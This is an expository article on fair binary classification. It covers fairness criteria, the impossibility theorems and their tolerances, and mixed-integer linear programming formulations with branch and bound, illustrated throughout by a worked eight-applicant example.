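# Fair classification by mixed-integer linear programming: global optimality guarantees compared with local search

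## Background: fair classification as an optimisation problem

Fair classification is the study of classifiers that must be accurate and also treat groups of people alike in some measurable respect. A binary classifier gives each case one of two answers, such as accept or reject. Most classifiers compute a score from the features of the case, where a higher score means that a positive outcome is more likely, and then accept everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Each past case has a label that records the true answer, such as 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. An accepted person with label 1 is a true positive, and one with label 0 is a false positive. A rejected person with label 1 is a false negative, and one with label 0 is a true negative. The error count is the number of false positives plus false negatives.

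Training a classifier is an optimisation problem. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) formulate it as choosing parameters θ from a permitted set Θ to minimise the total loss Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training cases, where f is the classifier and xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of case i. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the total is the number of errors. Fairness rules restrict Θ by excluding some classifiers, however accurate they are.

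A classifier that makes few errors overall may still make most of them on one group. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists hiring, lending, college admission and criminal risk assessment among the settings where this matters, and describes an early case. St George's Hospital Medical School built an automated screening system from its staff's past decisions. The staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English made more often, and the system came to link race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance. The link remained even after applicants' English improved. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that deleting a protected attribute such as race is a weak remedy, because other features often predict it. Researchers therefore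 compare a classifier's decisions across groups.

### Four criteria

Let TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in a group g of n people. Four ratios summarise how the classifier treats that group:

- acceptance rate: AR(g) = (TP + FP) / n
- true positive rate, the share accepted among people with label 1: TPR(g) = TP / (TP + FN)
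- false positive rate, the share accepted among people with label 0: FPR(g) = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision, also known as positive predictive value, the share with label 1 among the accepted: PPV(g) = TP / (TP + FP)

For two groups A and B and a tolerance ε, the criteria are:

- demographic parity: |AR(A) − AR(B)| ≤ ε
- equal opportunity: |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ ε
- equalised odds: |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ ε and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ ε
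- predictive parity: |PPV(A) − PPV(B)| ≤ ε

Setting ε = 0 requires exact equality. With more than two groups, the inequality applies to every pair. Predictive parity also has a version for scores, which requires the share of positive labels at each score to be the same in every group.

Demographic parity is the oldest of these ideas and resembles a rule in US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule uses the ratio of selection rates, while the definition above uses their difference. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was flawed. Demographic parity permits a lender to accept qualified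 people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match, and it can rule out a perfect classifier. Equal opportunity in lending means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity takes the decision-maker's perspective and requires an acceptance to carry the same information about a person from either group.

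### Eight applicants

A small example shows how much these criteria can differ. Eight people apply, and the classifier's only input is a feature x, which also serves as the score.

| x | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | B |
| True label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four people in A have label 1, against one of the four in B. This share is the group's base rate, here 0.75 and 0.25. Two thresholds deserve a close look:

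| | Accept the top three | Accept the top six |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate (A; B) | 0.75; 0 | 0.75; 0.75 |
| True positive rate (A; B) | 1; 0 | 1; 1 |
| False positive rate (A; B) | 0; 0 | 0; 2/3 |
| Precision (A; B) | 1; 0/0 | 1; 1/3 |

Accepting the top three applicants gives the highest accuracy of any threshold on x. Its only error is rejecting the applicant with x = 3, the only qualified person in B. It accepts nobody from B, so demographic parity fails by 0.75 and equal opportunity by 1. Equalised odds also fails by 1, although the false positive rates are equal.

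Accepting the top six makes one more error but reduces the first two gaps to zero. It does this by accepting two unqualified people from B, so the false positive rates now differ by 2/3, which violates equalised odds. Predictive parity also fails by 2/3, because everyone accepted from A is qualified but only one in three accepted from B is.

Under the top-three rule, B's precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so we cannot say whether predictive parity holds without adopting a convention. This problem also arises in practice with larger datasets. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) sort scores into bins and compare the groups within each bin, so they have to assume that every bin contains someone from every group. They left one census task out of their experiments because some models broke that assumption. The denominator of precision also depends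 on whom the classifier accepts, whereas the denominators of the other rates come from the data, and this difference matters for optimisation.

### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe score that US courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe answered that the score satisfied predictive parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that predictive parity made some difference in error rates between the two groups unavoidable.

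The argument is a matter of counting. Take a group of n people with base rate p. The classifier accepts TPR · p · n of those with label 1. A precision of PPV means (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so there are TPR · p · n · (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p) · n people with label 0 gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates. Only the factor p/(1 − p) differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the exact exceptions: equalised odds and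 predictive parity can coexist under unequal base rates only if the classifier produces no true positives or no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about three conditions on scores. Within each group, a share v of the people who receive a score of v must be positive (calibration). The average score of the positive people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of the negative people. All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

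Their proof is short. Let u be the average score of negative people in either group, and w that of positive people. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)u + pw = p. For the eight applicants, this gives 0.25u + 0.75w = 0.75 in group A and 0.75u + 0.25w = 0.25 in group B. These two lines cross only at u = 0, w = 1, where every negative person scores 0 and every positive person scores 1.

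Demographic parity also conflicts with other fairness criteria. With unequal base rates, a score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds at every threshold carries no information about the label, and no score satisfies both demographic parity and the score version of predictive parity, as Smola and Smola prove. If predictive parity requires only equal precision among the accepted, both criteria can hold. For example, accepting only the applicants with x = 8 and x = 3 gives both groups an acceptance rate of 0.25 and a precision of 1. The groups then differ among the rejected, of whom two in three are qualified in A and none in B.

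All of this takes the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption and let people change their behaviour in response to how an institution will classify them. The institution can then make the base rates equal across groups and satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity at once, though it may have to attach different consequences to the same decision in different groups. Setting consequences is a different policy instrument from a classifier, and the methods that follow all work on a fixed set of labels.

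### What a tolerance makes possible

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, or something close to it. Few institutions need a gap of exactly zero, and a positive ε changes the picture by an amount that depends on the data. Three sources of data recur in this literature:

- COMPAS, in this context, means ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their scores and whether they reoffended within two years.
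- Adult is a dataset from the UCI machine learning repository in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- The ACS tasks come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and ask for predictions of income, employment, health insurance coverage and similar outcomes.

The gap in base rates is 0.199 between men and women in Adult, 0.132 between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 0.086 between white and non-white Californians in the ACS income task, by Smola and Smola's figures. Their paper also supplies a bound that turns these gaps into limits on usefulness. Let ε be the gap in acceptance rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Then in each group

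|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p(A) − p(B)|.

The left side measures how well the decisions separate positive from negative people, and is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. With ε = ρ = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.50 on Adult and 0.76 on COMPAS. On the ACS income task the formula gives 1.16, which imposes no restriction. For the eight applicants, whose base-rate gap is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.2. A ceiling of 0.76 matters only if the features would otherwise allow better separation. Requiring both demographic parity and equalised odds at a tolerance of 0.05 may therefore reduce separation only a little on some real data and a great deal on other data.

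Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked the same question about equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision. They counted the combinations of rates, in steps of 0.01, that are arithmetically possible across a range of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 at a tolerance of zero to 199,314 at a tolerance of 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.05, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by less than 0.2.

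They then used a mixed-integer program on real data to look for a set of k people whose selection would meet all three constraints without loss of precision. For the ACS employment task in New York, where the sexes differ by 4.4 percentage points, such a set existed at every k. For results in a Ukrainian school examination in German, where rural and urban pupils differ by 18.4 points, none existed. The size of the gap does not fully explain these results, because the program also found no such set for the examination in Ukrainian, where the sexes differ by only 6.4 points. The outcome was also rare in that examination, at about 7% of pupils.

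The program in these experiments uses the labels to pick its k people, so a success shows that the constraints allow a good selection, but not that a classifier using only the features could make it. The results are also consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate fairness, in their sense, requires either approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Base rates 5 or 10 points apart are approximately equal if the tolerance is 5 points. It is therefore reasonable to seek several criteria at once, provided that the tolerance is not small compared with the base-rate gap.

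### Before, during or after training

A designer can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training. Constraints in training, often called in-processing, restrict the parameter set Θ that the learning algorithm searches. Post-processing changes the trained model's scores or decisions but not the model itself.

Pre-processing is attractive because any model trained on the cleaned data would automatically be fair, but the impossibility results apply here too. Smola and Smola show that if base rates differ, features that satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds for every model built on them retain no predictive signal. Constraints in training act on the classifier itself, so the designer must be able to retrain it. Post-processing works on top of any existing model, which Hsu and colleagues consider its main advantage in large commercial systems, but it can only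 use the information already in the score. Exact optimisation has been most useful for training constraints and post-processing, because both lead to a well-defined problem of finding the best permitted classifier or adjustment.

### Convex problems, local optima and integer variables

The difficulty of that question depends mainly on convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An optimisation problem is convex if its permitted set is convex and its objective never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. In a convex problem, a local optimum, which no nearby permitted solution beats, is also a global optimum, which no permitted solution beats. An algorithm can therefore stop as soon as no nearby permitted solution is better.

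Fair classification usually lacks this property, even with one feature and eight people. These are the results for every possible threshold:

| Number accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

As the designer accepts more applicants, the error count falls, rises, falls and rises again. The fairness constraint also splits the permitted set into pieces. With demographic parity at ε = 0.25, the designer may accept nobody, one person, or five or more, but not two, three or four. Suppose an algorithm starts by accepting nobody and moves one applicant at a time. Accepting the top applicant reduces the errors from four to three. The algorithm then stops, because going back would increase the errors and accepting a second applicant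 would break the constraint. The global optimum accepts six applicants and makes two errors, but the algorithm cannot reach it one applicant at a time, and nothing it has computed shows that a better solution exists.

We can try all nine thresholds, but with many features and thousands of people there are too many possibilities, so we need to describe the problem in a form that allows a systematic search. A linear program minimises a linear function of its variables subject to linear constraints. Linear programs are convex, and solvers can handle very large ones. Some fairness problems already have this form. For example, Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained yes-or-no classifier to satisfy equalised odds by solving a linear program with four variables, which are the probabilities of acceptance for each combination of group and original decision.

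A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values, often 0 or 1. This condition lets the program represent a yes-or-no decision about each person, or count an error as one whole error. It also makes the problem non-convex, because the point halfway between 0 and 1 is no longer permitted. The problem is still tractable because we can use a relaxation, an easier problem made by dropping or loosening constraints. The optimum of a relaxation can never be worse than that of the original, so it limits how good any permitted solution could be. In the example, the best threshold without the fairness constraint makes one error, which proves that no fair threshold makes zero errors.

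Dropping the whole-number condition turns a MILP into a linear program, called its relaxation. Solvers use the bounds from many such relaxations to prove that a solution is optimal. According to Justin and colleagues, how closely the relaxation resembles the original problem is often a better guide to the problem's difficulty than the number of variables or constraints.

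## Writing fairness rules as constraints on yes-or-no decisions

To write fair classification as a MILP, give each person i in the training data a variable zᵢ that equals 1 if the classifier accepts them and 0 if it rejects them. A person with label 1 adds 1 − zᵢ to the error count, and a person with label 0 adds zᵢ. The total is

errors = Σ (1 − zᵢ) over people with label 1, plus Σ zᵢ over people with label 0.

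The labels are constants, so this expression is linear: every variable appears alone, multiplied by a fixed number. Write z₈ for the decision on the applicant with x = 8, z₇ for the applicant with x = 7, and so on. For the eight applicants,

errors = 4 − z₈ − z₇ − z₆ − z₃ + z₅ + z₄ + z₂ + z₁.

Accepting nobody makes four errors, one for each qualified person. Each qualified person accepted removes one error and each unqualified person accepted adds one, so accepting the top six, four of whom are qualified, gives 4 − 4 + 2 = 2 errors. The designer can also weight the errors, and the objective stays linear. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, divide each error by the number of people with that label, so that a rare label matters as much as a common one.

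### Fairness criteria as pairs of inequalities

A group's acceptance rate is the sum of its z values divided by its size. Demographic parity limits the absolute difference between two such rates, and an absolute value is at most ε exactly when both the difference and its negative are at most ε. For the eight applicants this gives

- (z₈ + z₇ + z₆ + z₂)/4 − (z₅ + z₄ + z₃ + z₁)/4 ≤ ε
- (z₅ + z₄ + z₃ + z₁)/4 − (z₈ + z₇ + z₆ + z₂)/4 ≤ ε.

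Equal opportunity has the same form but includes only people with label 1:

- (z₈ + z₇ + z₆)/3 − z₃ ≤ ε
- z₃ − (z₈ + z₇ + z₆)/3 ≤ ε.

Equalised odds keeps those two inequalities and adds a pair for people with label 0:

- z₂ − (z₅ + z₄ + z₁)/3 ≤ ε
- (z₅ + z₄ + z₁)/3 − z₂ ≤ ε.

All six are linear because the data fix their denominators. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, sort the common criteria on this basis:

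| Criterion | Rate compared across groups | Denominator | Linear in z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | acceptance rate | people in the group | yes |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | people with label 1 | yes |
| Equalised odds | true and false positive rates | people with label 1; people with label 0 | yes |
| Equal accuracy | share of correct decisions | people in the group | yes |
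| Predictive parity | precision | people accepted | no |
| Equal false omission rates | share with label 1 among the rejected | people rejected | no |

Some formulations use a variable for each person's error instead of each person's acceptance. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, do this for scoring systems, which are linear classifiers with small whole-number coefficients. The two kinds of variable are interchangeable: the error variable equals zᵢ for people with label 0 and 1 − zᵢ for people with label 1. In error variables, the gap in acceptance rates becomes

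AR(A) − AR(B) = p(A) − p(B) + (FP(A) − FN(A))/n(A) − (FP(B) − FN(B))/n(B),

where p is a group's base rate and n its size. A perfect classifier therefore has a gap equal to the difference in base rates, and only errors can reduce it. For the eight applicants the difference is 0.5 and each error changes the gap by 0.25, so exact demographic parity costs at least two errors. Accepting the top six makes two. No other classifier, however complicated, could do better under that rule.

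### Tying the decisions to a linear score

With only these constraints, the solver can choose any z, including decisions that no function of the features could produce. Bell and colleagues' program for selecting k people worked this way. To get a classifier, we need to add constraints that make zᵢ a function of the features.

A linear classifier computes the score sᵢ = w·xᵢ − t, where w holds one coefficient per feature and t is the threshold, and accepts person i if sᵢ ≥ 0. The program optimizes w, t and z together, subject to zᵢ = 1 whenever sᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ = 0 whenever sᵢ < 0. Two big-M constraints enforce this. Each is a linear inequality that zᵢ switches on or off using a large constant M.

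First, acceptance must imply a score of at least zero. The inequality sᵢ ≥ 0 should apply when zᵢ = 1 and vanish when zᵢ = 0, so we subtract a term that is zero in the first case and large in the second:

sᵢ ≥ −M(1 − zᵢ).

The constraint sᵢ ≥ −M(1 − zᵢ) becomes sᵢ ≥ 0 when zᵢ = 1. When zᵢ = 0, it becomes sᵢ ≥ −M, which restricts nothing if no score can fall below −M.

Second, rejection must imply a negative score. A linear program cannot contain the strict inequality sᵢ < 0, so we require sᵢ ≤ −γ for a small positive margin γ and switch this off for accepted people:

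sᵢ ≤ −γ + (M + γ)zᵢ.

This constraint becomes sᵢ ≤ −γ when zᵢ = 0 and sᵢ ≤ M when zᵢ = 1. The second bound again has no effect if M is large enough.

The margin γ rules out a trivial solution. If γ = 0, the solver can set every coefficient and the threshold to zero, which makes every score zero. Both inequalities then hold whether zᵢ is 0 or 1, so the solver can copy the labels into z and report a perfect classifier. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) shows that this ambiguity is unavoidable in a formulation without a margin, because a score exactly on the threshold is compatible with either decision. With γ > 0, a score of zero always means acceptance. However, no rejected person may then have a score between −γ and 0, so γ should be small.

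M must be at least as large as any score the coefficients can produce. Němeček and colleagues scale the d features to lie between 0 and 1, and limit each coefficient in w to between −1 and 1 and the threshold t to between −d and d. These limits barely restrict the possible decisions, because multiplying all the coefficients and the threshold by the same positive number leaves the decisions unchanged. The weighted sum then lies between −d and d, so the score lies between −2d and 2d, and M = 2d is large enough. They set the margin to 10⁻⁶.

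For the eight applicants, d = 1 and M = 2. The feature is x/8, and setting w = 1 and t = 3/8 accepts the top six. The applicant with x = 2 has a score of −0.125, so the first constraint gives −0.125 ≥ −2(1 − z₂), or z₂ ≤ 0.9375. Since each z must be 0 or 1, z₂ = 0. The applicant with x = 8 has a score of 0.625, so the second constraint gives z₈ ≥ 0.3125, and therefore z₈ = 1.

These fractions explain why M should be no larger than necessary. With M = 1,000, the first constraint would allow z₂ to reach 0.999875 without the whole-number condition, which weakens the bounds a solver gets by dropping that condition. A large M can also cause rounding errors, because solvers treat a value close enough to a whole number, often within 0.00001, as whole. With M = 1,000,000, a z of 0.00001 permits a score of about 10, yet the solver would record that person as rejected.

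Yang and colleagues reduce M by computing it separately for each patient. Their coefficients are whole numbers from −10 to 10 and their features are binary, so a patient with five features equal to 1 needs an M of about 60, counting the intercept. A single M for every possible patient in their 77-feature sepsis data would be about 780. Their scores are whole numbers too, so with a margin between 0 and 1, the only score inside the margin is zero.

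### Why both constraints are necessary

Without fairness rules, the program would need only half of these constraints, those that force the error variable to 1 whenever the classifier is wrong. Minimising errors would keep the variable at 0 otherwise. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, point out that this reasoning fails once the program includes fairness constraints, because recording an error that never happened can make two groups look more alike. Němeček and colleagues bound their error variables from both sides for the same reason.

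For the eight applicants, accepting the top six violates equalised odds with ε = 1/3, because the false positive rates are 0 in group A and 2/3 in group B. If the constraints work in one direction only, the solver can keep this classifier and record a false positive for the applicant with x = 2, whom the classifier rejects. The recorded rate in A then rises to 1, the recorded gap falls to 1/3, and the recorded error count is three. The best thresholds that satisfy the rule also make three errors, so the solver may return either answer as optimal.

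Yang and colleagues' formulation forces an error variable up to 1 when the classifier makes an error, but relies on the objective to bring it down to 0 otherwise, and the objective also penalises unfairness. In their experiment on equal error rates for men and women, each error adds 1/n to the objective and the gap between the rates adds five times its size. While a gap remains, recording a spurious error in the group with the lower error rate adds 1/n to the objective and removes five divided by that group's size, which is more. The optimal variables can therefore understate the classifier's true gap. Adding the second big-M constraint would fix this.

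### Trees and rule sets

Some classifiers need no big-M constraint for a score, because their formulations already contain the decisions. A rule set accepts everyone who satisfies at least one of its rules, such as "income above 30,000 and no previous default". Let rₖ be 1 if the program selects rule k. The data show which rules each person satisfies, so two kinds of inequality determine the decision:

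- zᵢ ≥ rₖ for every rule k that person i satisfies
- zᵢ ≤ Σ rₖ over the rules that person i satisfies.

The first kind of constraint forces acceptance if the program selects any rule that the person satisfies, and the second forces rejection if it selects none. Günlük and Lawless use error variables and, for each person with label 1, replace the individual inequalities with a single one whose constant is the limit on the rule set's complexity. That constant is small, and the designer has to choose it anyway.

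Decision trees work similarly. A tree applies a sequence of tests to a person's features and gives everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, the same answer. In *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos, 2021), the program chooses a test for each branching point and an answer for each leaf, and further 0/1 variables record who receives the right answer, without any big-M constraints. The basic version again relies on the objective to push these variables to 1, so fairness constraints need one of the paper's fuller versions, which record the leaf that each person reaches.

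Justin and colleagues judge that tree and rule formulations take similar computational effort with or without fairness constraints. They expect the program to become substantially harder to solve when it must create decision variables and link them to a score by big-M constraints, as in regression. For 1,000 people and ten features, a linear classifier under demographic parity needs 1,000 binary variables, 11 continuous ones, 2,000 linking inequalities and two fairness inequalities. Each fairness inequality involves every person in the data. An early attempt, *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017), wrote demographic parity for a linear classifier as mixed-integer inequalities and found commercial solvers too slow to be practical on all but very small datasets.

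### Non-convexity from decisions that jump

The fairness inequalities are linear in z, but the problem is non-convex in the coefficients and threshold. A tiny change in the threshold usually alters no decision, but at some point a person's decision jumps from 0 to 1. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that in neural networks this jump destroys both convexity and differentiability, leaving gradient-based training without a useful gradient.

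Adding the other criteria to the table of thresholds for the eight applicants shows the effect on each:

| Number accepted, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
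| Gap in false positive rates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Gap in precision | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 |

With ε = 0.25, the thresholds permitted by demographic parity again have a gap. Thresholds of 4 and 8, which accept five people and one person respectively, are permitted, but a threshold of 6, which accepts three, is not. Equal opportunity permits k = 0, 6, 7 and 8. Equalised odds permits only k = 0 and k = 8, which make four errors each.

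The hole disappears if the classifier may give probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Tossing a coin between accepting one person and accepting five gives expected acceptance rates of 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B, which satisfies the constraint. *fairret* (2023), a framework for adding fairness penalties to training, notes that, in general, linear criteria of this kind define a convex set of fair classifiers. But a designer who wants a single linear classifier has to search over its coefficients, and convexity in the decisions does not carry over to them. Deza and colleagues note that problems of this type are NP-hard even if accuracy plays no part, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data. One example is finding the linear score that pushes one group's acceptance rate as far as possible below that of the whole population.

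### Non-convexity from ratios of unknowns

Predictive parity adds a separate difficulty because, as *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) points out, the denominator of precision depends on the classifier. For the eight applicants, one of the two inequalities is

(z₈ + z₇ + z₆)/(z₈ + z₇ + z₆ + z₂) − z₃/(z₅ + z₄ + z₃ + z₁) ≤ ε.

Multiplying by both denominators removes the fractions but leaves

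(z₈ + z₇ + z₆)(z₅ + z₄ + z₃ + z₁) − z₃(z₈ + z₇ + z₆ + z₂) ≤ ε(z₈ + z₇ + z₆ + z₂)(z₅ + z₄ + z₃ + z₁).

This contains products such as z₈z₅, which a linear program cannot include directly. There is one product for each pair of people from different groups, so there are 16 here and a million for two groups of 1,000. Hsu and colleagues encounter the same kind of product when they adjust scores, and they reformulate it with extra variables.

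Allowing probabilities does not help with predictive parity, because a mixture of two classifiers that satisfy it can violate it. Accepting the applicants with x = 8, 7, 6 and 3 gives both groups a precision of 1, and accepting those with x = 8, 5, 3 and 2 gives both a precision of 0.5, so each choice satisfies predictive parity. A coin toss between them accepts an expected 2.5 people from A, of whom 2 are qualified, and 1.5 from B, of whom 1 is qualified. The precisions are then 0.8 and 0.67. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) adds that the constraint is highly non-convex in a model's parameters even if the classifier is a convex function of them, and that training with a penalty for unequal precision may end in a local minimum.

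Jiang and Dobriban avoid the products by fixing a target precision q. Both groups are within ε of each other if each is within ε/2 of q, and for a given q that condition is linear:

- TP(g) − (q + ε/2) · accepted(g) ≤ 0
- (q − ε/2) · accepted(g) − TP(g) ≤ 0.

The method solves one linear program for each value of q on a grid and keeps the best result. It fixes q in each program because making q a variable would bring back the products of variables. If the classifier accepts nobody from a group, both inequalities become 0 ≤ 0 and hold automatically, so the method also requires a minimum acceptance rate in every group.

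Two measures in the work of Němeček and colleagues show how much the denominator matters in practice. The first multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall acceptance rate. The second is the difference between the subgroup's share of the accepted and its share of the rejected. The second equals the first divided by the product of the overall acceptance and rejection rates, so for any given classifier both measures identify the same worst-treated subgroup. The first needs only one linear constraint per subgroup. The second conditions on the decision, so Němeček and colleagues had to add variables for each person to represent one divided by the number accepted or rejected. With that version, the solver usually failed to find a useful solution within the time limit. When two measures suit the designer's purpose equally well, the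 one with a fixed denominator is worth choosing.

### More groups and more thresholds

Writing two inequalities for each pair of groups takes m(m − 1) inequalities for m groups, or 90 for ten. Jiang and Dobriban use a shorter equivalent, based on the fact that all the rates lie within ε of one another exactly when some value q lies within ε/2 of each rate. For the linear criteria, q can be an ordinary variable, so ten groups need only 20 inequalities.

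Some authors, including Deza and colleagues, instead compare each group with the whole population, which changes what a given ε means. If a group makes up a share s of the population, its difference from the overall rate is 1 − s times its difference from everyone else's rate. For a group that makes up 80% of the population, a gap of 0.5 from the remaining 20% is a gap of only 0.1 from the overall rate.

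A designer may also want a score to be fair at several thresholds, for instance because different offices will use different cut-offs. The program then needs a binary decision variable for each person at each threshold. Deza and colleagues enforce demographic parity on a grid of thresholds this way, so 1,000 people and 20 thresholds require 20,000 binary variables.

### A limit or a penalty

Fairness can also enter the objective as a penalty, instead of being a hard constraint with a fixed ε. The program then has an extra variable u, which must be at least the gap and at least the negative of the gap, and it minimises errors + λu for some positive weight λ. Minimising makes u equal the absolute gap, so the program remains linear. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos, 2019) uses a penalty that adds up each group's deviations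 from the overall rates, with one parameter setting the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In either approach, a designer who objects only to group B being accepted less often than group A can drop one of the two inequalities.

A program with a penalty always has a solution, but one with a hard constraint may not. This hardly matters for the linear criteria on acceptance rates, because accepting nobody makes every gap zero. But accepting nobody does not give equal accuracy, since it is the right decision for one in four people in A and three in four in B. Günlük and Lawless note that a program with such a constraint may have no solution for a given set of candidate rules.

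They still prefer a hard constraint because it directly limits how unfair the classifier can be. Non-convexity strengthens their case, since a penalty can miss compromises that a constraint would find. Suppose we measure violations of equalised odds for the eight applicants by the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The best thresholds make one error at a gap of 1, two at 2/3, three at 1/3 and four at 0. If the penalty weight λ is below 3, the penalised optimum is the most accurate threshold, with a gap of 1. If λ is above 3, the optimum is to accept everybody or nobody. At exactly 3 all four outcomes tie, so no value of λ singles out the classifiers in between. Limiting the gap to ε = 2/3 finds one with two errors.

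## How a solver proves that no better fair classifier exists

With 1,000 people there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible sets of yes-or-no decisions, so no computer can check them one at a time. Solvers for mixed-integer programs use branch and bound, which rules out large groups of these sets at once. Ailsa Land and Alison Harcourt (née Doig) invented the method (ZIB, 2026).

### Branch and bound, step by step

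1. Solve the relaxation, in which each z may take any value from 0 to 1. Its optimum is a lower bound on the number of errors. If every z happens to be a whole number, the solution is already permitted and the search is over.
2. Otherwise, pick a variable with a fractional value and create two subproblems, or branches. One fixes the variable at 0 and the other fixes it at 1. Every permitted classifier belongs to exactly one branch.
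3. Solve the relaxation of each branch. Its bound is at least as high as the bound it came from, since fixing a variable only removes options.
4. Discard a branch if its relaxation has no solution or if its bound is no better than the incumbent, the best permitted classifier found so far. If the relaxed solution is all whole numbers, it becomes the new incumbent when it improves on the old one, and the branch needs no further work.
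5. Split the remaining branches in the same way. The lowest bound among them limits what any undiscovered classifier could achieve. Stop when that bound meets the incumbent.

Consider the eight applicants under demographic parity with ε = 0.25. Each group has four people, so the numbers accepted from A and B may differ by at most one. The classifier accepts everyone whose x is at least t, so the score is x − t. With M = 8 and a margin of 0.5, the big-M constraints for each applicant are

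- x − t ≥ −8(1 − z)
- x − t ≤ −0.5 + 8.5z.

One optimal solution of the relaxation has t = 3. It fully accepts the applicants with x = 8, 7, 6 and 3, half-accepts those with x = 5 and 4, and rejects the other two. Each half-acceptance counts as half an error, so the bound is 1. A real threshold of 3 would fully accept the applicant with x = 4, but the relaxed constraint only requires z₄ ≥ 0.18.

This bound is weak because the solver could also reach one error if it chose the eight decisions freely, with no threshold, for example by accepting the applicants with x = 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3. At this stage, the big-M constraints do not tighten the bound.

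However, the relaxed solution does suggest a good threshold. Applying t = 3 properly accepts the top six, which makes two errors and gives both groups the same acceptance rate. This is the first incumbent. The solver now branches on z₄:

| Subproblem | Bound on errors | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| No variable fixed | 1 | 1 |
| z₄ = 0 | 1.375 | 2 |
| z₄ = 1 | 1.29 | 2 |

Rejecting the applicant with x = 4 requires t ≥ 4.5. The first constraint then limits z₃, the value for a qualified person in B, to 0.8125. The shortfall of 0.1875 counts as error and also widens the gap between the groups, and offsetting that adds another 0.1875 of error. The total error is 1 + 0.375 = 1.375. Accepting the applicant with x = 4 counts as one full error, and at the best threshold the second constraint also forces z₅ to be at least 0.29.

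The number of errors must be whole, so every classifier in both branches makes at least two errors and cannot improve on the incumbent. The solver therefore discards both branches, having used three linear programs to prove that no threshold satisfying the rule makes fewer than two errors.

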